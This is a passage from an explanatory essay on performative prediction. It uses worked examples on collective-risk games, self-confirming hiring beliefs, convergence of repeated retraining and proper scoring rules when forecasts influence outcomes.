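For example, let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, with θ between −1 and 1. A developer who starts at θ = 1 has a loss of −0.3. (Losses can be negative here because only comparisons between them matter.) On the current data, θ = 0.8 has a lower loss of −0.32, but once it is deployed, its loss is −0.192. Retraining again gives θ = 0.64 and a loss of −0.123 after deployment, and further rounds move both θ and the loss toward zero. Each update lowers the loss on the current data but raises it after deployment.

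When β = γ = 1 and θ is the distance of the forecast from 50%, this loss differs only by a constant from half the ordinary squared loss on a yes-or-no outcome. The town from the previous section with evenly spread tipping points, where R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, is therefore an example of this problem. If the newspaper forecasts the probability that a household will buy, the only accurate forecast is 50%, which has a squared loss of 0.25. A forecast of 100% leads 80% of households to buy and has a loss of 0.2. Every inaccurate forecast in this town has a lower loss than the accurate one.

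The result depends on the forecast being able to change how uncertain the outcome is. Suppose instead that a pollster predicts a candidate's margin of victory, and publishing the prediction shifts the expected margin but not the random variation around it. The expected squared loss is then a fixed variance plus the squared gap between the prediction and the expected margin. An accurate prediction makes that gap zero, so it is also optimal.

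Perdomo and colleagues also found that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by a distance of 1. For the newspaper, this limit is 20 points, and the two forecasts are actually about 4 points apart. In the example with ε = 0.8, the limit is 1.6, which rules out no permitted model because all of them are within 1 of the stable one. Farina and Perdomo regard it as an open question which natural conditions make the stable and optimal models coincide.

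### When stability means accuracy

For a single forecast of a yes-or-no outcome that can take any value from 0 to 1, stability under squared loss is the same as accuracy. The best forecast for the data from D(p) is the frequency R(p), so p is stable exactly when p = R(p). Likewise, a model that can assign any probability to each combination of features is stable exactly when each prediction matches the outcome frequency among the people who have those features and receive that prediction.

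Which forecasts are stable depends on the choice of loss. If the newspaper used absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, the best forecast for any event with a chance below 50% would be 0%. A forecast of 0% would then be stable, even though the shop would sell out in 30% of weeks.

The range of available models matters too. Suppose the newspaper publishes one figure for two equally large groups of shops, whose chances of a sell-out are 0.1 + 0.2p and 0.5 + 0.2p. The average is 0.3 + 0.2p, so 0.375 is stable again, but the groups sell out 17.5% and 57.5% of the time. The forecast is therefore off by 20 percentage points for every shop, although it is correct on average. Retraining can't correct this, because no other single figure fits the data better.

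Perdomo's 2025 paper therefore defines stability relative to a chosen set of rival models. The predictor need not belong to that set. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, a predictor that passes suitable calibration checks is stable in this sense. The richer the set of rivals, the more errors stability rules out. The newspaper's figure of 0.375 would no longer be stable if the rival models included ones that gave each group of shops its own figure.

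## How can two perfectly accurate forecasts leave a group better or worse off?

To compare how well off different forecasts leave people, we need a model that includes their payoffs as well as the forecaster's loss. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025) built one in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*. In their game, each person's best choice depends on what the others do, and everyone reads a forecast of those choices before acting. They write that earlier work on performative prediction had ignored this dependence between people.

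### The collective risk dilemma

The game is a collective risk dilemma, in which everyone in a group may lose something unless enough of them make a sacrifice. It comes from an experiment in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). A later study, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, describes the rules. Six people each received €40, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they hadn't contributed. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game. Most groups missed the target, and even at a risk of 90%, only about half reached it.

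At that risk, the group can succeed or fail even if everyone acts in their own interest. If each person gives a total of €20, the fund reaches exactly €120 and each keeps €20. If one of them gave nothing instead, the group would fail and that person would have a 10% chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average. If nobody gives anything, each person also keeps €4 on average, and no one can do better by contributing, because one person can't raise €120 alone.

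The version with forecasts reduces each person's decision to a single choice between cooperating and not cooperating. It has four quantities:

- The endowment B is what each person starts with.
- The cost c is what a person pays to cooperate.
- The threshold T is the share of the group that has to cooperate for the group to succeed.
- The risk r is the probability that people lose their endowment if the group fails.

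If the group succeeds, each cooperator ends up with B − c and everyone else with B. If it fails, those who didn't cooperate end up with (1 − r)B on average, and cooperators end up with less because they also paid the cost.

Suppose a group of N people needs M cooperators, where M is TN rounded up to a whole number. Someone who knows what the others will do can then work out the best reply:

1. If at least M others cooperate, the group succeeds anyway, so it is better to save the cost.
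2. If fewer than M − 1 others cooperate, the group fails anyway, so again it is better to save the cost.
3. If exactly M − 1 others cooperate, this person's choice decides the result. Cooperating gives B − c and not cooperating gives (1 − r)B on average, so cooperating is better if c is less than rB.

A person therefore cooperates only when the group is exactly one cooperator short and the cost, c, is smaller than the expected loss, rB. If c is greater than rB, nobody cooperates, and the only accurate forecast is that nobody will.

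### Why accurate forecasts are Nash equilibria

The forecast in this game is a list of who will cooperate and who won't. Suppose that everyone trusts it fully, so that each person expects the others to do what the list has them doing and chooses the best reply. (In the full model, people's trust depends on how accurate past forecasts were, which matters for the later question of whether a forecaster should weigh welfare as well as accuracy.)

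A Nash equilibrium is strict if anyone who changed only their own choice would be worse off. If a forecast predicts a strict Nash equilibrium, a reader who expects everyone else to choose as predicted does best only by making their own predicted choice. Everyone makes their predicted choice, so the forecast comes true because people believed it.

Conversely, if a fully trusted forecast comes true, everyone has chosen a best reply to what the others actually did, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Unless c equals rB, this game has no ties, so all its equilibria are strict and the accurate forecasts are exactly the Nash equilibria.

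These are equilibria among the people who read the forecast. Anagnostides and colleagues matched stable models to Nash equilibria of a different game, in which the forecaster is one of the players.

### Three people who all depend on each other

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each have an endowment of 1. Cooperating costs 0.2, the risk is 0.4 and the threshold is 2/3, so at least two of them must cooperate to meet it. The expected loss of 0.4 is greater than the cost, so anyone who expects exactly one of the others to cooperate will cooperate too.

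If the forecast is that nobody will cooperate, Ann expects no help from Ben or Cara, and one cooperator isn't enough, so she keeps her money. Ben and Cara reason the same way, so the forecast is right about all three. Each has a 60% chance of keeping the endowment, so the total expected payoff is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

If the forecast is instead that Ann and Ben will cooperate and Cara won't, Ann expects Ben to be the only other cooperator and the group to fail without her, so she cooperates. Ben cooperates for the same reason. Cara expects two cooperators without her, so she keeps her money. This forecast is also right about all three, but the total payoff is 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.6.

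| Forecast | What people do after reading it | Predictions that are right | Total expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cooperates | Nobody cooperates | 3 of 3 | 1.8 |
| Only Ann cooperates | Ben and Cara cooperate | 0 of 3 | 2.6 |
| Ann and Ben cooperate | Ann and Ben cooperate | 3 of 3 | 2.6 |
| All three cooperate | Nobody cooperates | 0 of 3 | 1.8 |

All three are better off when two of them cooperate than when nobody does. Even Ann and Ben, who give something up to cooperate, end up with 0.8 each instead of an expected 0.6. None of them would choose the forecast that nobody cooperates, but someone who checked only its accuracy would find nothing wrong with it.

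The two forecasts that are wrong about everyone lead to the same two totals. If people read that all three will cooperate, each concludes that the other two are enough and keeps their money, so the group fails. If they read that only Ann will cooperate, Ann expects no one to join her and keeps her money, but Ben and Cara each cooperate, expecting to be the second cooperator the group needs, so the group succeeds.

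This is a case of strong performativity because raising the predicted number of cooperators from zero to one raises the actual number from zero to two.

There are also three possible forecasts in which two people cooperate, one for each person who could be left out. All three are accurate and have the same total payoff, but they differ in who keeps the full endowment. A forecaster who has settled on the better outcome therefore still has to choose who that person will be.

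### How large the difference can be

In a group where everyone depends on everyone else, the best possible state has exactly M cooperators, because any more would pay the cost without changing the result. The total payoff is then NB − Mc. The worst equilibrium is the one in which nobody cooperates, with a total of N(1 − r)B. The ratio of the best state to the worst equilibrium is

(NB − Mc) / (N(1 − r)B),

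which simplifies to (B − Tc) / ((1 − r)B) when TN is a whole number. Game theorists call this kind of ratio the price of anarchy.

For Ann, Ben and Cara, the ratio of the better outcome to the worse one is 2.6/1.8, or about 1.44. It depends mainly on the risk, r. If r rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the better outcome is still worth 2.6, because a successful group never faces the risk, but the worse one falls to 0.3. The ratio is then about 8.7, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1. With r still at 0.4, making cooperation almost free would raise the ratio only to about 1.67.

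The best state here is also an equilibrium, so the ratio measures how much the choice between two accurate forecasts can matter. This holds only if the group needs at least two cooperators. If one were enough, a forecast that nobody would cooperate would lead anyone who read it to cooperate, making the forecast false.

### When the only accurate forecast is the bad one

People often depend only on those close to them. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara stand in a line with Ben in the middle, and each person's group is that person and their immediate neighbors. Ann's group is Ann and Ben, Cara's is Cara and Ben, and Ben's is all three. The threshold is still 2/3 of each group, so both members must cooperate in Ann's and Cara's groups, and at least two of the three must cooperate in Ben's.

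Ann and Cara will each cooperate if they read that Ben will. Ben will cooperate only if he reads that exactly one of the other two will. A forecast that Ben will cooperate can't be accurate, because both of his neighbors would then cooperate too, and Ben would no longer be needed and would keep his money. If the forecast is that Ben won't cooperate, Ann and Cara have no reason to cooperate either. The only accurate forecast is that nobody will cooperate, which gives a total payoff of 1.8.

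All three would be better off if they all cooperated, with 0.8 each and a total of 2.4. A forecast of that outcome would not come true, because Ben would see that he could save 0.2 and still succeed. But a forecast that Ann and Ben will cooperate and Cara won't would lead all three to cooperate. It is wrong about Cara, so a forecaster who insisted on being right about everyone would have to reject it.

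An accurate forecast of full success, meaning that every person's group reaches its threshold, exists if c is less than rB and there is a set of cooperators that meets two conditions:

- Each cooperator's own group has exactly as many cooperators as it needs, so that no cooperator could stop without making that group fail.
- Each non-cooperator's group already has enough cooperators.

When everyone depends on everyone else, any M people meet both conditions. In the chain with a threshold of 2/3, no set of people meets both. Ann's and Cara's groups can both succeed only if all three people cooperate, which gives Ben's group one cooperator too many.

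A higher or lower threshold can remove the problem:

| Threshold in the chain | Accurate forecasts | Total expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Only Ann and Cara cooperate | 2.6 |
| 2/3 | Nobody cooperates | 1.8 |
| 1 | Nobody cooperates, or everyone does | 1.8 or 2.4 |

At a threshold of 1/2, Ann's group needs only one cooperator. If she read a forecast that nobody would cooperate, she would cooperate, so that forecast can't come true. At a threshold of 1, Ben can no longer leave cooperating to his neighbors, because his group needs all three people to cooperate. The forecaster can choose between two accurate forecasts only at this threshold. This doesn't settle which of the two outcomes repeated retraining would lead to.

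### Correct beliefs about workers

In the collective risk dilemma, people read a forecast about themselves. A prediction can also affect outcomes through a decision-maker who acts on it, like the bank that charges high-risk borrowers more. Coate and Loury (1993) modeled such a case in hiring and promotion in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* In their economic model, employers' beliefs about a group of workers take the place of the published forecast.

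The model has two groups of workers that employers can tell apart. The groups are equally able, in the sense that the cost of acquiring skills varies in the same way within each. All workers want a skilled job, which pays more, but only those who have trained can do it well. Employers can't observe directly who has trained. A belief confirms itself as follows:

1. Employers believe that a certain share of a group has trained.
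2. They see each worker's result on an imperfect test or interview, and interpret it in the light of that belief. The lower the share they believe has trained, the better the result they demand.
3. Workers decide whether to train before they meet an employer. They compare the cost with how much training would improve their chance of a skilled job, given the standard they expect to face.
4. If the standard is so strict that even trained workers often miss out, fewer people find training worthwhile.
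5. Employers find that the share who trained is what they believed.

Because each group can settle at a different self-confirming belief, employers can be right about both groups and still treat them differently.

Coate and Loury's simplest version has a test with three results: pass, fail and unclear. Suppose a quarter of trained workers pass and the rest get an unclear result, while a quarter of untrained workers get an unclear result and the rest fail. A skilled job is worth 1 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An employer gains 1 by putting a trained worker in a skilled job and loses 3 by putting an untrained one there. Employers will therefore give a skilled job to someone with an unclear result only if there is at least a 75% chance that they have trained.

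| | Group that employers believe is 75% trained | Group that employers believe is 25% trained |
|---|---|---|
| Trained workers among those with unclear results | 90% | 50% |
| What employers do about unclear results | promote | don't promote |
| Chance of a skilled job with training | 100% | 25% |
| Chance of a skilled job without training | 25% | 0% |
| Share who train | 75% | 25% |
| Share who get a skilled job | 81% | 6% |
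| Average payoff per worker, after training costs | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Employer's average payoff per worker | 0.56 | 0.06 |

In the first group, training raises the chance of a skilled job by 75 percentage points, so everyone whose training cost is below 0.75 trains. These workers are 75% of the group, as employers believed. In the second group, training raises the chance by only 25 points, so only 25% train, which also matches what employers believed.

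The response function here resembles the one for the town where every household had the same tipping point. If employers believe that less than half of a group has trained, 25% will train, and if they believe that half or more has, 75% will. Small errors in the employers' beliefs don't change how they treat unclear results, so both outcomes are stable.

Coate and Loury's general version allows for many possible test scores. In it, the belief that nobody in a group has trained is also self-confirming, because employers then promote nobody from the group and training is pointless. They prove that at least two other self-confirming beliefs exist if the skilled job is valuable enough to workers, or if employers gain enough from promoting a trained worker relative to what they lose from promoting an untrained one.

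### Who loses

Workers in the second group lose the most. Those with training costs between 0.25 and 0.75 don't train, though they would have in the first group. Those who do train have the same skills as trained workers in the first group, but three quarters of them don't get a skilled job.

Employers also lose, because they have fewer trained workers to choose from. The first group doesn't benefit either, since the two groups don't compete for a limited number of skilled jobs in this model. Coate and Loury prove more generally that when several beliefs about workers are self-confirming, both workers and employers are better off under a more optimistic one.

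An employer who concluded from experience that the second group was less able would be wrong about the cause, even though the 25% figure is right. But understanding the cause wouldn't be enough to change the figure. Workers train before they know which employer they will meet, so a single employer who relaxed the standard would promote more untrained workers without persuading anyone else to train.

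In the example, an employer large enough to influence workers' decisions could raise its average payoff from the second group from 0.06 to 0.56 by promoting workers with unclear results in both groups, once the second group's members had responded by training. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) uses performative prediction to distinguish two kinds of hiring policy. An employer who only reacts to the existing workforce ends up with a stable policy, while one who anticipates how workers will respond can choose an optimal policy. Somerstep, Sun and Ritov prove that, under certain conditions, stable policies can maintain a large skill gap between two otherwise equal groups, whereas every optimal policy almost closes the gap if the test is accurate enough.

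Optimal policies don't always benefit workers. When Somerstep and colleagues simulated a labor market with a continuous range of skill levels, optimal policies generally produced more skilled workers than stable policies did but left workers worse off overall. When competition between employers set wages, optimal policies also no longer reduced discrimination appreciably.

### Moving a group to the better outcome

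A better test would help, because the low outcome depends on employers having to guess who is qualified. In *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019) extended Coate and Loury's model to software that assesses people on many features at once. They show that if some available rule can identify every qualified person in every group without error, there is only one equilibrium in which anyone is qualified, and each group then reaches its highest achievable level of qualification. They note that such perfect rules are rare in practice.

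Requiring employers to promote both groups at the same rate may not work. With the numbers above, if the second group is less than a sixth of the workforce, the most profitable way to comply would be to promote more of its members rather than fewer of the first group's. To reach 81%, employers would promote everyone in the second group with an unclear result and two thirds of those who fail. Untrained workers would then have a 75% chance of a skilled job, and trained workers a 100% chance. Training would again add only 25 percentage points, so only 25% would train. The second group would get far more skilled jobs, but employers would still correctly believe that most of its members lacked the skills, and would return to the strict standard if the rule ended. Coate and Loury also describe conditions under which such a rule is certain to eliminate the difference in beliefs.

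Economists disagree about whether money for training would help. According to the survey *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025), a group in this position can't escape even with the resources to train, because employers still regard its members as less productive. In the example, this is true only of small subsidies. Paying each member of the second group 0.1 toward training would raise the share who train from 25% to 35%, too little to change what employers do. Paying 0.25 would raise it to 50%, and employers who noticed would start promoting people with unclear results. After that, 75% would train even without the subsidy. Liu and colleagues likewise find that subsidizing the cost of becoming qualified raises the disadvantaged group's qualification rate in equilibrium.

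The example assumes that employers soon notice when more workers train. In laboratory experiments by Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), participants acting as firms received a subsidy for hiring workers from the group that had faced discrimination. Discrimination almost disappeared during the subsidy but mostly returned to its original level afterwards, partly because firms' and workers' beliefs were slow to change. Only long-lasting subsidies had somewhat more durable effects.

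## Which outcome does repeated retraining reach?

Developers who repeatedly retrain a model publish a first forecast, fit the next one to what happens, and continue until the forecasts stop changing. The final forecast depends on which basin of attraction the first one was in, not on a choice between the forecasts that would come true. In Heitzig's startup example, any first forecast below 80% leads to 10%, and any above 80% leads to 90%.

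*Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2021) shows how to estimate such basins for models with many parameters. It studies gradual retraining, in which each update moves the model a small step toward the best fit. The paper compares this with an ideal process that always moves toward lower performative risk, and gives conditions under which retraining ends at or near a particular local minimum of that risk. It concludes that the starting point may matter a great deal in many real settings.

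The size of a basin gives the probability of ending at its outcome only if we know how the forecaster picks the first forecast. If all first forecasts for the startup are equally likely, retraining ends at 10% four times out of five. But a forecaster who begins with the 85% success rate of an earlier group of startups will end at 90%.

### A hundred people who need fifty cooperators

Góis and colleagues worked out the basins for the collective risk dilemma when everyone depends on everyone else. The forecast is again a list of the people who will cooperate. Everyone trusts it fully and responds at the same time. To retrain for accuracy in this game, the forecaster publishes what each person just did as the next forecast.

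Suppose there are 100 people and the group needs 50 cooperators. People in this game cooperate only when the group would otherwise be exactly one short, so each person cooperates only if the list names exactly 49 others. The number of names on the first list therefore determines how many people cooperate in every later round:

| Names on the first list | Cooperators after the first forecast | Cooperators after the second | Cooperators from then on |
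|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 51 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A list of 49 names is the exception. Each person on it counts only 48 others and keeps their money, while each of the 51 people not on it counts 49 and cooperates. The group succeeds once, with 51 cooperators. The next list has 51 names, so everyone counts at least 50 others and keeps their money.

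Retraining thus settles within two steps, and only a first list of exactly 50 names leads to lasting success. If the first list is equally likely to have any number of names from 0 to 100, the chance that it has exactly 50 is 1 in 101.

Góis and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 generalizes this to a group of N people that needs at least two cooperators. From the second step on, the probability that anyone cooperates is at most some constant divided by N. Among 10,000 people with the same 50% threshold and equally likely counts, that probability is 1 in 10,001.

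The exact rate depends on how the forecaster draws the first list. The theorem covers a family of methods, including the one that makes all counts equally likely. A forecaster who instead tossed a fair coin for each of the 100 people would list exactly 50 of them about 8% of the time. With 10,000 people, the chance of listing exactly half would be about 0.8%, which is small but much larger than the 1 in 10,001 chance when all counts are equally likely.

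Small groups can do much better. Ann, Ben and Cara, who need two cooperators, reach the good outcome from any starting list with one or two names, which is six of the eight possible lists. In a group of 98 people who need 50 cooperators, retraining may never settle. If the first list has 49 names, the other 49 people cooperate, and the two halves swap roles in every later round. Each forecast gives the correct total but is wrong about every person, and the group stays one cooperator short.

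With 100 people, a correct list of 50 names and a correct empty list are both performatively stable, because retraining leaves them unchanged. If the forecaster accidentally adds one name to the list of 50, cooperation collapses and doesn't return. But if the forecaster accidentally adds up to 49 names to the empty list, cooperation returns to zero within two steps. Occasional errors would therefore end cooperation much more easily than they would restore it.

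### Networks and cycles

Góis and colleagues also simulated retraining on scale-free networks, in which most people have few connections and a few people have very many. Each group again consisted of a person and their neighbors, and its threshold was cooperation by half its members. For each network size, they generated five networks and tried ten random first forecasts on each. The share of time that groups spent below their threshold approached 100% as network size increased.

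The simulations didn't always settle. In the larger networks, retraining ended in a repeating cycle of forecasts more often than in a single one.

Repeated retraining can produce a cycle. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara stand in a line with Ben in the middle, and everyone in a group must cooperate for it to succeed. If the first forecast is that Ann and Cara will cooperate and Ben won't, Ben cooperates because he expects both neighbors to. Ann and Cara depend on Ben, so they don't. The next forecast is therefore that only Ben will cooperate, so Ann and Cara cooperate and Ben doesn't. The two forecasts alternate forever. Each is wrong about everyone, and no group ever succeeds, although a forecast that all three will cooperate would have come true.

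### How much depends on the assumptions

This cycle occurs only if all three people respond at once. If they instead decide in turn, and the forecaster updates the list after each decision, the outcome also depends on the order of decisions, not just on the first forecast. If Ben goes first, he joins Ann and Cara, and all three keep cooperating. If Ann goes first, she drops out, and soon nobody cooperates.

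If the 100 people take turns deciding and the first list has 60 names, people on it drop out one at a time until 50 remain, and then each of them has a reason to stay. Every list of 50 or more names therefore leads to lasting success, as does a list of 49 if someone who isn't on it decides first. If every list length is equally likely and people decide in random order, taking turns raises the chance of success from 1% to about 51%.

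Other research on games also finds that timing matters. In *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018), players who take turns making their best reply always reach a Nash equilibrium, while players who move simultaneously may not. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) compares different orders of play across all possible games. In large games, players who take turns in a fixed rotation almost never reach an equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action, but players who move in a random order almost always reach one if it exists. These results concern whether play settles at all, whereas in the group of 100 the timing affects where it settles.

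The assumption that people respond simultaneously is reasonable for a weekly forecast that everyone reads before the same deadline, but less so for a live traffic map.

The theorem also depends on people's motives. Suppose people were glad to cooperate whenever the list named at least 49 others, even if the group didn't need them. Any first list with 49 or more names would then lead all 100 people to cooperate, and they would keep doing so. The chance of lasting success would again be about 51%, even with simultaneous responses. Success is so fragile in the original game because people drop out as soon as they expect others to do enough.

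The assumption of full trust matters less. In the complete model, a person who only partly trusts the forecast also relies on a private guess about what others will do. With a cost of 0.2 and a risk of 0.4, cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance that the group is exactly one cooperator short of the threshold is above 50%. Suppose each person in a group of 100 guesses that the others all cooperate independently with the same probability. Under that guess, the chance is at most about 8%. If trust then falls much below one half, no forecast can lead anyone to cooperate, so distrust makes the good outcome harder to reach. Góis and colleagues also trained neural networks to make accurate forecasts for networks of 20 people whose trust varied with past accuracy. These forecasts also led to very low cooperation, unless the threshold was only 20% or 30%.

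The theorem also assumes that the forecaster sees what everyone did. But a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on the observed cases can prevent convergence to a stable model even where the usual theorem would guarantee it. The paper's remedy is to assume the worst plausible outcomes for the unobserved cases, which keeps the model within a bounded distance of the true stable one.

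### When retraining forgets its starting point

Hardt reaches a much more hopeful conclusion for a different kind of response. Hardt assumes that part of each outcome is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model. On a video site, for example, this could be the effect of a video's quality on how long people watch it. The rest is feedback, since the site shows a video more prominently if it predicts a longer watch time.

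Write q for a video's quality and f for its predicted watch time. The average watch time is then

m = aq + bf,

where a is the strength of the signal and b the strength of the feedback. The developer retrains with squared loss plus a penalty δf², which discourages large predictions. For a given m, the best new prediction minimizes

(f − m)² + δf².

The slope of this expression is 2(f − m) + 2δf, which is zero when f = m/(1 + δ). Substituting the watch time produced by the old prediction gives the update:

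new f = (aq + b × old f) / (1 + δ).

The effect of the old prediction is multiplied by b/(1 + δ) in each round. If b is positive and the developer chooses a penalty above b − 1, this factor is less than 1 and the starting point gradually stops mattering, however strong the feedback is. The predictions converge to

f = aq / (1 + δ − b).

Suppose the signal strength is 0.2, the feedback strength is 1.5 and the penalty is 1. Each update is then 0.1q + 0.75 × old f, and predictions settle at 0.4q, which is 4 minutes for a video of quality 10. For that video, a developer who starts with a prediction of 0 minutes reaches 3.8 after ten rounds, and one who starts with 20 reaches 4.9.

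However, the penalty makes the prediction inaccurate. When the site predicts 4 minutes, people watch for 0.2 × 10 + 1.5 × 4 = 8 minutes, twice the prediction. Further retraining doesn't correct this, because the penalty lowers every new prediction by the same proportion.

Without a penalty, the only accurate prediction would be −0.4q, or minus 4 minutes for this video. Watch time can't be negative, and predicting this way would rank the best videos last. Retraining wouldn't reach this prediction anyway, because feedback of 1.5 moves predictions further from it each round.

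Hardt emphasizes that the final predictions rank the videos correctly even though their level is wrong. Every prediction ends at 0.4 times the video's quality, so the best video still comes first. A correct ranking may be all that a site needs to order its recommendations. If so, it can also drop the penalty and instead rescale all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the ranking under any strength of positive feedback, unless the predictions start out exactly opposite to the signal.

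The ranking is reliable only if feedback is equally strong for all videos. Suppose its strength is 0.5 for a video of quality 10 and 1.5 for one of quality 5. With the same signal and penalty, the predictions settle at 1.3 and 2. The worse video ranks higher because it benefits more from prominent display.

Hardt also applies this reasoning to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If 10% of the text in each round is human and the latest model generated the rest, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10% per round. With no human text, an ideally trained model doesn't change from round to round. The gap shrinks much more slowly if developers keep all their old data and add new text in the same proportions. In the long run, they then need about a thousand times as many rounds as they have already run to halve the gap.

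### Why this doesn't resolve a choice between outcomes

This does not conflict with the theorem about the group of 100, because Hardt's basic model offers no choice between outcomes. Its response is a straight line, which crosses the diagonal only once unless the two are parallel. The result of regularized retraining does not depend on the starting point, but in this model different starting points could never have led to different accurate predictions.

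More than one prediction can again be accurate if outcomes have limits. Suppose the site measures watch time relative to an average video, and no video can be more than 10 minutes above or below the average. For the video of quality 10, the response is 2 + 1.5f, cut off at −10 and 10. Three predictions are now accurate: −10, −4 and 10. Retraining without a penalty leads to 10 if the first prediction is above −4 and to −10 if it is below, so a good video would stay at −10 if its first prediction happened to be too low.

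With a penalty of 1, retraining leads to a prediction of 4 from every starting point, and the actual figure is again 8. The penalty has therefore replaced three accurate predictions with one inaccurate prediction. Viewers probably benefit in this case, since the good video is no longer at risk of disappearing. But the method doesn't guarantee this, because the result depends on the signal, which can be harmful. For example, if people watch upsetting videos for longer, retraining will rank those first.

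Hardt extends the analysis to some curved responses. In one of them, the outcome is yes or no, and the straight line describes its log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no". With a signal of 0.2 and feedback of 1.5, the only accurate forecast short of certainty is about 40%. Unpenalized retraining moves away from it, toward 0% or 100% depending on the starting forecast. The model formally has a single stable point only because log-odds can't represent complete certainty.

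### Finding a stable forecast under strong feedback

When feedback is weak enough for there to be only one stable model, it doesn't matter where retraining starts. Several papers from 2026 examine what a forecaster can find without that assumption.

Just above the weak-feedback limit, finding a stable model can already be very hard. Anagnostides and colleagues proved this even for squared loss and a straight-line response, provided that the model's parameters have to stay within limits. Their proof takes a fixed-point problem that is already known to be hard, with some rule T, and hides it in the response

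R(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x),

where λ is small. The outcome is then almost the same as the forecast x, whatever x is. Every model looks nearly stable, much as a startup forecast of 78% produced an outcome of 77.6%, and locating one that really is stable to high precision means solving the original problem.

They also show that better algorithms can't get around this if they learn only by trying a model and seeing which model retraining would produce next. The number of trials can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. These results are about finding any stable model. Finding the stable model that is best for people is at least as hard, since it also means finding a stable model.

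Random mixtures of models avoid this difficulty, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* shows how to find them with online algorithms, which update a model as each new observation arrives. An online algorithm is called no-regret if, over time, its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight for the same data. The paper proves that picking at random from all the models a no-regret algorithm has used gives a mixture as close to stable as required, however people respond. Because the algorithm's own models produced the data, a mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on those data, apart from sampling noise that averages out.

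For losses such as the squared error of a single forecast, retraining becomes a no-regret algorithm if the developer uses all past data instead of only the latest. In the earlier example, where an event happens only after a forecast below 50%, forecasts retrained on the latest outcome alternate between 0% and 100% forever. If the forecaster instead publishes the average of all outcomes so far, the forecasts after an initial 0% are 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%, and they approach 50% over time.

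The no-regret guarantee doesn't determine which outcome people will get when there are several. Suppose Heitzig's system advises a series of similar startups. It tells the first founder that the chance of success is 40%, and it tells each later founder the share of startups that have succeeded so far. The first startup has a 31% chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, the second founder hears a forecast of 100% and has a 95% chance. If it fails, the second founder hears 0% and has a 5% chance. Luck in the first few cases can therefore send the system toward either outcome, and the guarantee holds in both cases.

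Allowing mixtures even adds stable solutions. If no alternative beats either of two models on that model's own data, none can beat a random choice between them on the combined data. A system that tossed a coin for each founder to decide whether to announce 10% or 90% would therefore also be stable.

Farina and Perdomo address a practical drawback of online algorithms, which may have to deploy a very large number of models. A big social media platform might collect plenty of data every day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In Farina and Perdomo's method, the forecaster uses the data from each deployed model to find the direction in which its loss would fall. The forecaster then discards the part of the search space that lies the other way, deploys a model from the middle of what remains, and repeats. At the end, the forecaster calculates a probability for each model tried,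 without further deployments. The number of deployments is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and each extra decimal place of precision adds a fixed number more. Farina and Perdomo prove that, when high precision is required, no method can do much better in the worst case.

If feedback is weak, the average of the models in the mixture is nearly stable, so the forecaster no longer needs to randomize. If feedback is strong and several stable models exist, the first few cuts can determine which one the method reaches. For a single forecast, the method works much like repeatedly halving an interval. In the startup example, a search of the whole range tries 50% early. The resulting success rate is below 50%, so the method discards every higher forecast, including 90%, and converges to 10%. If the developer had allowed only forecasts above 70%, the same method would have ended at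 90%.

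## Which outcome does a score for accuracy reward?

A developer who retrains a model takes each outcome as given and moves the forecast toward it. A forecaster who knows how people will react can instead work out what each forecast would cause and publish the forecast with the best expected score.

A scoring rule awards points according to the forecast and what happens. It is proper if forecasters who can't affect the event get the most points on average by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gets fewer on average. The Brier score, which is squared loss with a minus sign, is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers train large language models on a version of the logarithmic score.

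### Scores for the startup

An accurate forecast of p has an expected squared loss of p(1 − p). For Heitzig's startup, whose founder and investors react to the forecast, this gives the following losses, along with those for the two most extreme forecasts:

| Forecast | Chance of success it produces | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
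| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

Among the three accurate forecasts, 10% and 90% have the same loss, so the score gives a forecaster no reason to prefer likely success to likely failure. It does give the forecaster a reason to avoid 80%, even though the founder would much rather have an 80% chance of success than a 10% chance.

However, the forecasts with the best score are 0% and 100%, and neither is accurate. Each is wrong by five points, but announcing it makes the result so much easier to predict that the loss falls to 0.05. A forecaster who cared only about this score would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

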